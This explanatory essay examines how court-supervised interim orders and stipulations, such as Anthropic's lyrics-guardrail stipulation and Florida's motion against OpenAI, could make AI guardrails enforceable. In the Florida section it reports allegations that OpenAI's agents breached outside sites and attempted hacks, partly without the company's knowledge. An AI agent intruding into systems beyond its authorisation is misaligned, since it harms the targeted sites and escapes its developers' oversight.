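# Court-supervised interim commitments as a model for verifiable AI guardrails

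## What a court-supervised interim commitment is

A court-supervised interim commitment is a duty about conduct that binds a party to a lawsuit while the case is pending, before any court has found anyone liable. The party may promise it, or a judge may impose it. In cases about artificial intelligence, the duty can concern a guardrail, which is any measure meant to stop a model from producing a certain kind of output. In January 2025, for example, a federal judge approved an agreement that required Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to maintain guardrails against reproducing song lyrics, as Music Business Worldwide reported in *Universal Music, Concord Music, ABKCO welcome court-approved ‘guardrails’ in Anthropic AI dispute*.

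Such duties arise in cases like Florida's against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General's Office filed its *Complaint* (2026) in the circuit court of Highlands County on 1 June, accusing the company of designing and selling the chatbot negligently, failing to warn of its dangers and misrepresenting its safety. OpenAI moved the case to federal court. Six weeks after the filing, the two sides were still arguing over which court should hear it, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). On 28 September the attorney general, James Uthmeier, returned to the Highlands County court to request a temporary injunction, an order that would bind OpenAI until the case ends. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, lists Uthmeier's demands: no new models without independent safety guardrails, no minors in Florida on ChatGPT,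 no data from children under 13 without parental consent, no misleading claims about safety, and limits on how the chatbot uses the first person and prolongs conversations.

A trial with expert witnesses and OpenAI's internal documents may be years away, and ChatGPT stays on sale in the meantime. The judge therefore has to decide whether to grant the motion before knowing if Florida is right. Waiting could leave children using a dangerous product until the trial, while granting the motion could keep OpenAI from months or years of work that it had every right to do. Uthmeier has suggested a way around this dilemma by inviting Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to join the request, arguing that the company had itself called for limits of this kind. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesperson as replying that the company wanted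 policies for the entire industry, "not just one company".

### Why these disputes reach judges

A few years ago a suit like Florida's might well have ended early. Social media companies used to defeat such claims at the outset by citing the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online services from liability for what their users post. *Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes how plaintiffs now direct their claims at the design of the product, and how judges increasingly let those claims proceed to discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. The plaintiff in the first case against a chatbot company, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, got past the motion to dismiss in May 2025, and Character.AI and Google later settled with her before trial. By mid-2026 a New Mexico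 jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers and endangering children, and a California jury had awarded $6 million against Meta and Google over one plaintiff's social media addiction.

The number of lawsuits is unclear. Chapman and colleagues report dozens of cases with hundreds of plaintiffs in their summary but hundreds of cases in their introduction, and both figures include both chatbot and social media cases.

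Their more important claim is that damages alone rarely change what a company does, because a profitable company can absorb the payment. They base this on a review of nearly 100 earlier remedies, in fields that include consumer privacy and public health, and they want courts to order changes in conduct as well. Tech Justice Law, one of the three organisations behind their report, has acted as co-counsel for people suing chatbot companies, so the advice comes from the plaintiffs' side. But Florida is asking for such changes, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Litigating Technology Design* notes that a settlement between Meta and a group of states has since set binding protections for young users of Facebook and Instagram.

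Courts can also compel disclosure, a power the public lacks. In Bloomberg Law's *Major Tech Verdicts Serve to Check Industry as Regulation Stalls*, Chapman says that documents from discovery show how companies "define acceptable trade-offs between safety, engagement, and revenue". For anyone trying to verify a promise about an AI model, access to such documents may matter as much as the court's power to punish.

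Final remedies come at the end of a case, and a case that settles early may never produce a ruling on what the product should do. Courts therefore need separate tools for the period before trial.

### The legal forms

The fastest form of interim relief is the temporary restraining order, an emergency order that lasts days or weeks, until the court can hear both sides on an injunction. In April 2026 a woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe asked a San Francisco court for one. She alleged that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that the chatbot had fed his delusions about her. The *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026) sought to bar him from every OpenAI product and to make the company ensure that he had opened no new accounts. On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until 6 May, the date for deciding on a longer injunction, according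 to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order changed nothing for him that day, but it prevented OpenAI from restoring his access before 6 May.

California's courts follow their own procedure, but federal courts follow Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which Elias, Muller and colleagues (2026) reprint in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies*. Under that rule, a judge can issue a restraining order without telling the other side, but only if sworn facts show that irreparable harm would occur before the other side could be heard. The order expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side agrees to more time.

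A preliminary injunction is a pretrial order to do or stop doing something until the court decides the case. The other side must have notice of the request. The name varies by place, and Florida calls it a "temporary injunction." Walker and Lotz corrected their article, which had first called it an emergency injunction.

If Altman had accepted Uthmeier's invitation, the result would probably have been a stipulated order, an agreement between the parties that becomes a binding court order when a judge signs it. Anthropic's lyrics commitment took this form. Irish, British and similar courts use a comparable device called an undertaking, a promise that a party makes to the court itself and that the court can enforce like an injunction. A company can agree to either without admitting wrongdoing.

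A consent decree is a negotiated final order that a court supervises, often for years. Strictly, it is not an interim commitment, because it ends the dispute. It matters here because American courts and agencies have gained most of their experience of supervising companies' conduct through consent decrees. A document's title can also mislead. The order that closed the US government's 2023 case against Amazon, which Chapman and colleagues cite, is titled "Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction" and is not interim.

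| Form | Who writes it | How long it lasts | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary restraining order | The judge, often from the applicant's draft | Days or weeks | Contempt |
| Preliminary injunction | The judge, after notice to the other side | Until the court decides the case or changes the order | Contempt, or in some countries a penalty payment |
| Stipulated order (interim) | The parties; the judge signs | As long as its text provides, commonly until the case ends | Contempt, sometimes after a notice-and-repair procedure |
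| Undertaking | The party that gives it, often after negotiation | Until the date or event it names, or until the court releases the party | Contempt, as with an injunction |
| Consent decree | The parties; the judge approves | Often years | Contempt, or a court order extending or tightening the terms |

Contempt is a court's finding that a party disobeyed its order, and it can lead to fines and other sanctions. The judge normally decides the sanction after the breach. With a penalty payment (*dwangsom* in Dutch), the court instead sets in advance the sum the party will owe for each day or instance of breach. Dutch courts routinely use penalty payments, which are part of the background to the March 2026 order against undressing images made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI.

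### What an order can reach inside a chatbot

A user's message passes several points at which a company can stop it, and each is a different kind of guardrail.

The company can first restrict who has access. An account block shuts out one person, as in Doe's case, and an age check shuts out a group. A regional restriction withholds the product or a feature from everyone who appears to be in a given place, usually judging by their network address. This may suit a court with authority over one state or country, though users can get round it with software that disguises their address. Next, an input filter, which is a separate program, scores the message and can reject it before the main model processes it. If the message gets through, the model receives it together with system instructions, the company's written directions for how the model should behave. The model may then decline because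 of a trained refusal, a tendency developers built into its parameters by training it on examples. Last, an output filter can scan the finished answer and withhold it, for example when it matches a protected lyric.

A person with an ordinary account sees an answer or a refusal and can seldom tell which layer produced it. Account blocks are even harder to check from outside, because only the locked-out user and the company can observe them directly. System instructions are usually hidden, and a company can rewrite them in minutes. Trained refusals change more slowly, but a new version of the model may not keep them. Outsiders can study these refusals directly only if the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that others can run the model themselves. Even then, the filters and account checks stay on the company's servers.

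Anyone can test a chatbot's outputs by prompting it. Pennsylvania sued the companion-chatbot company Character.AI in May 2026 over bots that posed as licensed doctors. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*, reports how the newsroom Spotlight PA then repeated the state's test on other companion services. A reporter picked a ready-made character or described a doctor, listed hypothetical symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Bots on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number when prompted. This is good evidence that the guardrail was missing or weak on those sites. However, the test doesn't measure the failure rate, which is the share of relevant requests that produce a forbidden output. If the bots had refused, so few conversations would have shown very little about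 whether the guardrail worked.

Florida's first demand is different because it concerns work inside the company. No one can tell from using ChatGPT whether OpenAI is developing a new model without independent guardrails.

### Clear, checkable, enforceable

A promise about a guardrail can fail in three ways. It may be unclear, so that honest people could disagree about whether an act breaks it. It may be clear but impossible for anyone outside the company to check. Or outsiders may be able to see a breach but have no way to make the company stop.

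In Doe's account of the months before her lawsuit, a voluntary policy failed in all three ways. She alleges that in August 2025 OpenAI's automated safety system flagged the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and deactivated it, and that the next day a human reviewer judged the deactivation a mistake and restored his access. If so, the system and the reviewer reached opposite results on the same account, which suggests that the policy did not settle what should happen. Doe also says that OpenAI warned none of the people the man had named in his chats, including her, so nobody at risk knew there was a decision to question. Even if she had known, she would have had no court order to invoke against the reversal.

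Judge Kahn's order dealt with the same guardrail far more clearly, requiring one account to stay locked until a stated date. Enforcement is also simple in principle, since Doe can take a breach back to the judge. Checking compliance is still the weak point. The man can test the lock by trying to log in, but Doe cannot, and neither she nor the court can tell from outside whether he has opened a second account under another name. Her request that OpenAI "ensure" he had not done so depends on records that only OpenAI holds.

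In US federal courts, Rule 65 requires every injunction to state its terms specifically and describe the required or forbidden acts in reasonable detail, without referring to the complaint or another document. Much of what companies publish about safety is too vague to meet that standard. Florida's complaint opens with a screenshot of the line "Built with safety in mind" from ChatGPT's parental-controls page, to which the state replies "Not so," according to Orlando Weekly. The state can argue that the line deceives parents, but no judge could order a company to obey it. Florida's own demand for "independent safety guardrails" would have a similar problem if an order simply repeated those words, because they don't specify whom the guardrails must be independent of, what they must stop, or how reliably they must stop it.

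Enforcement depends on who may go to court and whom the order binds. In the Pennsylvania Department of State's case against Character.AI, the *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) relies on a medical licensing statute that lets the state seek an injunction without showing that anyone was individually injured. Governor Josh Shapiro's administration is seeking a preliminary injunction in that case. The statute gives the state a broad right to sue, but the resulting order would have a much narrower reach. A federal injunction binds the parties, their officers, employees, agents and lawyers, and others who act in concert with them, provided they have actual notice of it. State courts follow broadly the same principle. OpenAI's complaint about rules for "just one company" is fair on this point, because even with an order against Character.AI, the five services that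 Spotlight PA tested could keep giving out licence numbers until someone sued them too.

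## How an interim order is obtained

A plaintiff has to persuade a judge to issue an interim order, usually on partial evidence and long before trial. Federal judges decide these requests with a four-part test from the 2008 Supreme Court case *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*. The plaintiff must show that she will probably win the case, that she will probably suffer irreparable harm without an order before the case ends, that the balance of hardships favours her, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. Harm is irreparable when money awarded later could not make up for it.

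In *Winter*, environmental groups wanted to protect whales by limiting the Navy's sonar training off southern California. The lower courts imposed limits partly because irreparable harm to the whales was possible. The Supreme Court ruled that a possibility was not enough. It also lifted the two limits that the Navy had challenged, because even real harm to the whales would not outweigh the Navy's need to train with sonar. A plaintiff can therefore prove serious harm and still lose, which matters for any request to hold back a product with hundreds of millions of users.

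Defendants tend to insist on all four parts. When Sumi Kim asked a Virginia federal court in 2025 for an emergency order against nine companies and universities, OpenAI argued in its opposition that the judge could refuse if even one part was not met. State courts can apply a looser test. California judges weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning and the harm each side would suffer in the meantime, and a strong showing on one makes up for a weaker showing on the other. Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe’s Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) relies on the California test.

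### The test applied to a model's outputs

A plaintiff's chance of winning an interim order depends heavily on how settled the law is, and trademark owners have had the easiest time. In February 2026 Judge Eumi Lee barred OpenAI from using the name "cameo" for features of its video generator Sora, because the video service Cameo would probably prove infringement, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Blocked From Using ‘Cameo’ Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit* (2026). Two months later Judge Trina Thompson barred the company from using the name "io" for devices, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Barred From Using ‘io’ Name for Devices in Trademark Suit* (2026) reports. Both judges applied familiar law, and a company can change a name without changing its model. Under a 2020 statute, judges also presume irreparable harm once a trademark owner has shown likely success. A person who complains about what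 a chatbot wrote has no such presumption, and first has to argue that negligence, product liability or copyright law covers the answer.

Causation is often hard to prove, because a person's actions usually come between the chatbot's answer and the injury. In the Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown*, a lawyer not involved in Doe's case called the causation there "very attenuated." OpenAI makes a similar argument in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

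Test outputs can also prove less than they seem to. At a hearing in the lyrics case, the music publishers appeared to concede that they or their investigators had typed some of the prompts that produced lyrics. In March 2025, Judge Lee, who also presides over that case, dismissed their claims about infringement by Claude's users because the complaint alleged only that unnamed users might ask for lyrics. She left open whether an investigator's prompt could count, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*. The publishers could amend those claims, and the ruling did not affect their main claim, that Anthropic itself had copied the lyrics.

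Irreparable harm is easier to show when an output injures a person than when it costs a business money, because damages cannot undo a death threat or a fake nude photograph. The harm must also be likely to happen before trial, so a working guardrail is often the company's best defence. If the model already refuses to produce such outputs, the judge may see no urgent need for an order.

A judge may grant an injunction even after a company changes course. In the "io" case, OpenAI decided in February 2026 to drop the name, and offered either a stipulation ending the restraining order against it or a delay of the injunction motion until 2027. The other side refused because the offer gave "no meaningful assurance", according to a ruling of the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026), and Judge Thompson granted the injunction. A guardrail written as system instructions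 is even easier to reverse than a branding decision.

A plaintiff who cannot show an injury of his own cannot obtain an interim order. In March 2026, Seth Brunell asked the Vermont Superior Court for an emergency order to stop OpenAI from altering its language model (*Seth Brunell v. Open AI Opco, LLC*, 2026). The judge refused a day later, finding neither irreparable harm nor standing, the personal stake that entitles someone to sue.

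The balance of hardships depends on which guardrail the plaintiff wants. Locking one account costs a company almost nothing, and keeping a filter that already runs costs little more. Retraining a model or withholding it from the market can be very expensive, and the judge has to weigh that cost against a harm the plaintiff has not yet proved. The public interest can favor either side. The public gains if a chatbot stops helping stalkers, but millions of people use the same chatbot lawfully, and a filter broad enough to catch every forbidden answer will block many permitted ones.

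### Why the publishers and Anthropic settled half of their dispute

The music publishers had asked Judge Lee to make Anthropic keep its existing guardrails against reproducing lyrics and stop using their lyrics to train future models. The blog post *Parties agree to stipulation Anthropic maintains “already implemented Guardrails”*, from Chat GPT Is Eating the World, reports that at the hearing the judge "strongly recommended" an agreement. The parties reached one on the guardrails, which left her nothing to decide on that request. The stipulation therefore disposed of that part of the motion as moot, while the training request stayed open.

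Anthropic gave up little by agreeing to maintain its guardrails. It kept its existing design and admitted no fault. TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies* reports that the company had told the court it had always had guardrails, and that any lyrics that slipped through would have been "a 'bug,' not a 'feature'". After that, it could hardly refuse to keep them. If Anthropic had contested the order, the judge might have set stricter terms or found that it was probably infringing copyright, a finding other plaintiffs would have quoted.

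The publishers no longer had to prove that they would probably suffer irreparable harm from outputs that Anthropic said it was already blocking. That would have been difficult, because effective guardrails weaken the evidence of future harm. They also got a promise that they could ask the judge to enforce if Anthropic broke it. These motives are inferred from the positions the parties took, but the same incentives exist in any case where the company already has a guardrail and the plaintiff mainly fears losing it.

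### Why the judge refused to bar training on the lyrics

The publishers' agreement to the stipulation weakened the rest of their motion. In March 2025 Judge Lee refused the half about training, partly because most of the evidence of damage to the publishers' reputation concerned Claude's outputs, which the stipulation already covered. The publishers had complained, for example, that songwriters might not get proper credit and that people might use the lyrics in AI mash-ups. The remaining declarations described unlicensed use as "damaging" or "harmful" in general, but identified no specific injury from training.

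Their evidence of financial harm was no better. According to Loeb & Loeb, the publishers showed no lost deals or worse terms in existing licensing markets, and the judge considered their predictions about the new market for AI training licences speculative. She added that damages could compensate them for such losses. This was a difficulty for the publishers, because stronger evidence of a market in which AI companies pay for lyrics would also make their losses easier to price.

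The request's scope was a separate problem. The lawsuit concerned hundreds of works, but the injunction would apparently have covered hundreds of thousands, including songs that the publishers might acquire later. Anthropic objected that keeping an undefined library of lyrics out of its training data would be "virtually impossible". Judge Lee largely agreed. She thought the request's "enormous and seemingly ever-expanding scope", as TorrentFreak quotes her, would make an order hard to manage and enforce.

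Because the publishers had failed to show irreparable harm, the judge did not weigh the remaining parts of the test or decide whether training on lyrics is fair use, the exception in US copyright law on which Anthropic relies. A better-documented request for a fixed list of songs might therefore fare differently. It is hard to say whether the publishers would have done better by refusing to settle their claims about outputs. They would have kept their evidence about reputation, but a judge would still have had to work out which songs the order covered.

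### The emergency route in *Doe v. OpenAI*

Doe's case moved much faster than most injury suits against OpenAI. On 8 April 2026 her former boyfriend left custody because the state had taken too long to transfer him from jail to a mental health facility. Her lawyers contacted OpenAI the same day, sued on 9 April, applied for a restraining order on Friday 10 April and got it the following Monday. In February, in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy had grouped twelve injury cases and paused nearly all activity in them until a coordinating judge took over.

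Besides the account lock, Doe wanted OpenAI to tell her if the man tried to use ChatGPT, to warn the police and other potential victims if it had reason to think him a threat, and to hand over his chat logs. OpenAI agreed to block the account but rejected the rest, according to The Decoder. OpenAI says it suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation, but Doe's lawyers say it agreed to do so only after they gave notice of the motion on 9 April. Judge Kahn ordered the lock and gave OpenAI until 17 April to provide the logs to Doe's lawyers, Bloomberg Government reports. The logs were probably the greater gain for her, since OpenAI had not offered them and she had no other way to get them.

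Her argument on harm was strong. The man had threatened her life, and her lawyers told The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that he contacted her immediately after his release. Edelson PC argued that OpenAI, by contrast, could suspend an account "with the click of a button". The lawyers also cited a letter that OpenAI had sent to the Canadian government after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, in which it promised to strengthen how it refers dangerous users to the police. They wrote that Doe was asking for no more than that. Even where no court could enforce such a voluntary promise directly, a plaintiff can cite it as evidence that compliance would burden the company little. For the same reason, the lawyers asked the judge to waive the bond, the security that an applicant normally posts to cover losses from an injunction that should not have been granted.

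The emergency order did not restrict ChatGPT's outputs. In the lawsuit, Doe also wants OpenAI to stop offering therapy through ChatGPT, prevent psychological diagnoses of identifiable people, and add safeguards against reinforcing delusions. A judge could not sensibly have written such rules from one weekend's worth of papers. The hearing on a longer injunction was set for 6 May, but press coverage does not make clear what the court decided that day or whether the account stayed locked.

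### Free speech and Section 230

The man whose account OpenAI locked was not a party to the case, and the judge did not hear from him. Before the ruling, law professor Eugene Volokh pointed out in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access* (2026) that Doe's lawyers had not discussed whether the order would unconstitutionally interfere with the man's use of ChatGPT to create speech. OpenAI raised the issue at the hearing, relying on *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. It argued that banning someone from ChatGPT for every purpose would be similarly overbroad. Volokh's account of the hearing, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), is based on the notes of an assistant who attended. As he understands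 it, the judge did not discuss the man's rights.

The First Amendment restrains only the government, so OpenAI can lock an account on its own initiative. Volokh accepts this, but a court order is government action, and he cites Supreme Court cases that limit officials' power to suppress speech by pressing private companies to do it for them. A better argument for Judge Kahn's order is that it was far narrower than the law in *Packingham*. It covered one man's accounts for about three weeks, after an arrest and an order committing him to a mental health facility. Volokh concedes that an emergency order may be justifiable in such circumstances. He mainly doubts that a judge can issue one in a separate case without hearing the user. A court could meet much of that objection by notifying the user and letting him respond before it extends the lock.

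An aside by Volokh shows why such a hearing would be useful. Doe's application quoted a chat title, "Fetal suffocation calculation", as a sign that the man was planning violence. Volokh read the exhibits and thought it more likely referred to the man's theories about sleep apnoea in pregnant women. He admits that this is a guess, but the man, who could best have explained the title, was not in the courtroom.

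Orders about outputs raise the broader question of whether the text a model generates is itself protected speech. If it is, an injunction that forbids some of it before trial is a prior restraint, which American courts rarely allow. *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), from the think tank TechFreedom, argues that model output is protected. The free speech group FIRE took the same side in the *Garcia* case against Character.AI, where the judge let the suit proceed and was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) called her approach unduly narrow and urged an immediate appeal. The case settled before an appeals court decided the question, so the next company to face an injunction over its outputs can raise it again.

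Section 230, which protects services that carry other people's posts, offers companies a separate defence. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), the California Supreme Court relied on it to free the review site Yelp from an order to remove a user's reviews. The defence is weaker for chatbots, because the company's own model composes the answer and the statute does not protect a company for content it helped to create. A company has a better argument when the user supplied the material, such as an uploaded photograph or pasted text. Section 230 does not apply to copyright claims, so it could not have helped Anthropic in the lyrics case.

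A stipulated order avoids most of these arguments because a company that agrees to a limit gives up its own objection to it. The company's users could still object, since they have not agreed to the limit.

### Florida's motion against OpenAI

Florida's September motion is far more ambitious than Doe's and combines two different sets of facts, one about children and the other about OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The state alleges that OpenAI collects personal information from children under 13 without their parents' consent, in breach of federal law, and does too little to keep minors off ChatGPT. On agents, Walker and Lotz report that Florida cites a breach of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, attempted hacks of US government websites, and unauthorised access to an Australian health department site. Stan adds an attack on the coding service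 RubyGems. Sutton (2026) reports in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* that some of this happened without OpenAI's knowledge. The motion also relies on a news report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, though they know of no real-world harm from most of those they have examined so far.

The state uses these facts to support its two main demands, the ban on minors and the bar on new models without independent guardrails. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* calls these "third-party guardrails", which suggests at least that OpenAI could not certify its own.

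The demand about minors looks easier to grant because it concerns an existing product and a definable group of users in Florida. Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026) reports that when the state first sued in June, OpenAI replied that it already had a tool for predicting users' ages, a more protective version for minors and anyone whose age it was unsure of, and parental controls. OpenAI can cite these measures to argue that no order is necessary, but they also help Florida by showing that the company can treat minors differently.

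The demand about new models has much the same weakness as the publishers' request about training. It leaves the guardrails undefined and also reaches far beyond the state. OpenAI cannot stop developing a model in Florida alone, so a judge in Highlands County would in effect be setting conditions for the company's research everywhere. The harm is also harder to connect to Florida. An agent's intrusion into an Australian website is evidence that OpenAI sometimes loses control of its systems, but does little to show that someone in Florida will probably suffer irreparable harm before trial.

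On hardship, Florida argues that OpenAI has already endorsed what the state is asking for. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," the state's lawyers write. This is more persuasive as rhetoric than as a legal argument, because OpenAI replied that it wants rules for the whole industry. Its spokesperson also said that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves".

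OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models when Florida filed the motion. The pause ended on 1 October, and the company now runs this training without live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). OpenAI could use these changes to argue that the emergency has passed. Florida could reply, as the plaintiff in the "io" case did, that a change OpenAI can reverse at will gives no real assurance. The court appears not to have ruled on the motion by early December 2026.

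### An Irish undertaking and a failed request by xAI

In Ireland, an undertaking can quickly end an urgent application. In August 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission, X's lead privacy regulator because the platform has its European base in Dublin, asked the High Court to stop X from using Europeans' personal data to train Grok. Within days X undertook not to use the data it had taken from European users' public posts between 7 May and 1 August. In September X agreed to make the undertaking permanent, and the commission ended the case.

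As with the lyrics stipulation, the company bound itself without any court deciding whether it had broken the law. But this undertaking covered training data, and nobody can tell from Grok's answers whether a particular post went into its training. The privacy group noyb objected at the time that it was unclear what had happened to European data already in X's systems. The Irish case shows how quickly a regulator can obtain a promise about training, but it offers little help with checking whether the company kept that promise.

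In Minnesota, the AI company sought the injunction. On 7 May 2026, the state passed a law, by 197 votes to 1, against AI products that generate nudified images of people. The law was to take effect on 1 August, with penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. xAI, which already faced the Dutch order over such images, sued on 27 July and asked the court to suspend the law during its challenge. Judge Donovan Frank refused a temporary restraining order on 31 July and a preliminary injunction on 4 September.

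The delay damaged xAI's case. Judge Frank wrote that a company that genuinely feared irreparable harm would have acted sooner, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), a press release from the winning side that quotes the ruling directly. The judge also found that the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply" towards the state.

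In assessing urgency, the judge also considered changes that xAI had already made to Grok. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports xAI's statement that, by the time of the ruling, it had disabled nudification for users in Minnesota and its moderation of their image-editing prompts had risen by more than 10%. xAI warned that it could lose money and users by changing Grok, but the judge found that it had not shown such losses to be likely soon. Its compliance presumably also made the threatened penalties less likely.

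Future plaintiffs may find those changes useful. xAI says it had restricted one feature in one state within weeks, which will make it harder for an AI company to argue that a regional guardrail is impossible. Judge Frank did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment. xAI maintains that the law can restrict protected expression, including some consensual images, and can punish a provider for what users create even if the provider has safeguards. The company filed a notice of appeal on the day of the ruling.

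## How the Anthropic song-lyrics commitment is written and what followed

The music publishers first asked for an injunction against Anthropic in November 2023, in a federal court in Tennessee. Seven months later that court found it had no jurisdiction over the company and transferred the case to California, where the publishers refiled their motion. Judge Lee heard it on 25 November 2024, the parties signed their agreement on 30 December, and she made it an order on 2 January 2025. The agreement came more than 13 months after the publishers' first request and committed Anthropic to something the company said it was already doing.

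All of Anthropic's duties fit on a single page of Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025). They are easy to read, but several key terms are undefined.

### Keeping the existing guardrails

Anthropic's first duty is to "maintain its already implemented Guardrails" in its current models and products, so it cannot switch them off during the lawsuit, even if they block too many harmless requests. The order defines the guardrails only as measures by which Anthropic "asserts that it seeks to prevent infringing outputs of copyrighted content", which could mean an input filter, an output filter, a trained refusal, system instructions or all of these. The law firm Pillsbury pointed out soon afterwards that the details remained redacted. Publishing them would help people get round the guardrails, but the parties could have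 given the judge a sealed description, and the order mentions none.

The order also gives no failure rate. Anthropic can comply by keeping its guardrails as effective as they were in January 2025, whether they then stopped nine in ten requests for lyrics or only half. The word "asserts" shows that the publishers accepted only that Anthropic makes the claim about its guardrails, and the judge made no finding about it. That is reason enough to doubt the view, discussed in Tech Policy Press' *What Anthropic's Deal With Music Publishers Does and Doesn't Do*, that Anthropic had won a legal acknowledgment that its guardrails might work.

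### New models and changed guardrails

The order also covers models and products that Anthropic introduces later, since a promise about current models alone would have lost much of its value at the next release. Anthropic must apply guardrails to them "in a manner consistent with" the existing ones. Anthropic clearly cannot launch a new version of Claude with no protection for lyrics, but "consistent" could refer to the method or to the result. If a new model has memorised more songs than its predecessor, the same filter might let more lyrics through. Anthropic could then say that it had applied a consistent guardrail, while the publishers pointed to the worse results. The duty for new models also concerns guardrails on "text input and output", which fits filters better than trained refusals and leaves some doubt about lyrics that a product speaks or sings.

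Anthropic may expand, improve or change its guardrails without asking anyone, as long as the changes "do not materially diminish the efficacy of the Guardrails". It needs some freedom because users keep finding ways round filters, and a company that had to get a judge's permission for every update would probably protect lyrics less well. But the order does not record how effective the guardrails were to begin with, so there is no baseline for judging whether they have become less effective. It does not specify a set of test prompts or who would run them. It also does not require Anthropic to keep the old version for comparison or to tell the publishers about changes.

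The word "materially" is also a problem. If a guardrail failed on 2% of requests for lyrics before an update and 4% afterwards, Anthropic could say that its success rate had fallen only slightly, from 98% to 96%, while the publishers could say that its failure rate had doubled. Both would be right, and the order gives the judge no way to choose between the two measures.

### The notice and the written answer

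While the case is pending, the publishers can notify Anthropic in writing that the guardrails are not effective at stopping Claude from copying their lyrics. Anthropic must respond "expeditiously" and investigate, and the publishers must cooperate in good faith. Anthropic must then either explain in detail, in writing, when and how it will address the problem or state clearly that it does not intend to.

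The right to refuse is a loophole, but a refusal has some value for the publishers because Anthropic must put it in writing and they can take it to the judge. They can also ask the court for expedited help at any point, and nothing in the text makes them wait for Anthropic's answer first. The lack of a deadline for either the investigation or the answer matters more, since Anthropic could take several months before the publishers had a clear complaint about delay.

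The procedure also leaves the publishers to detect failures. Anthropic has no duty to report regularly or to let anyone audit its system, so the publishers have to prompt Claude themselves or rely on what discovery turns up. Even a test that finds a failure may not prove a breach. The publishers can complain that the guardrails are not effective, but Anthropic promised only to keep them about as effective as they were. If the guardrails had always missed a certain kind of request, Anthropic could respond to a notice about it by saying that it had kept them exactly as they were.

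The notice procedure covers only the lyrics of songs that these publishers own or control. Book authors and newspapers cannot use it, although the definition of the guardrails mentions copyrighted content in general. The procedure includes partial copies and derivative works of the lyrics, and the list of songs changes as the publishers buy and sell catalogues. Judge Lee later refused to bar training on the lyrics partly because that request also lacked a fixed list of songs. An open list causes less trouble in the notice procedure, because the publishers can name the song when they complain and Anthropic does not have to know the whole catalogue in advance.

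### The power to enforce, and *Kokkonen*

Anthropic also agreed to submit to the California court's jurisdiction in any dispute over the stipulation, so it cannot use the defence that had succeeded in Tennessee. The court may enforce the agreement "by all lawful and appropriate means". The order sets no penalty, so the judge would have to decide on one after a breach.

The background to that enforcement clause is *Kokkonen v. Guardian Life* (1994). Kokkonen, an insurance agent, settled a lawsuit with the company he had worked for, and the federal judge signed a dismissal order that did not mention the settlement. When the two sides later disagreed about whether Kokkonen had to return certain files, the judge ordered him to comply with the settlement. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the judge had no power to do so. A settlement is a contract, and a federal court cannot enforce it merely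 because the court heard the original lawsuit. The court can enforce it if the dismissal order includes the settlement's terms or states that the court keeps jurisdiction over them. Otherwise, the injured side usually has to file a new suit in state court.

Judge Lee can enforce her own orders while the lyrics case is pending. She signed the text containing Anthropic's promises, so a breach would violate a court order as well as a contract, and the publishers would not need to file a new lawsuit over it.

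The stipulation's effect after the case ends is much less certain. The notice procedure runs only while the case is pending, but the duty to maintain the guardrails has no end date, and the enforcement clause covers "any dispute involving this stipulation". The publishers could argue that both the duty and the clause survive. Anthropic could answer that the agreement replaced a request for interim relief and lapses with the final judgment, as a preliminary injunction would. Anthropic's reading seems stronger. If the parties settle, the publishers would be wise to put the guardrail terms into the dismissal order itself, or at least a sentence that keeps the court's jurisdiction over them, because *Kokkonen* makes it dangerous to rely on a private agreement.

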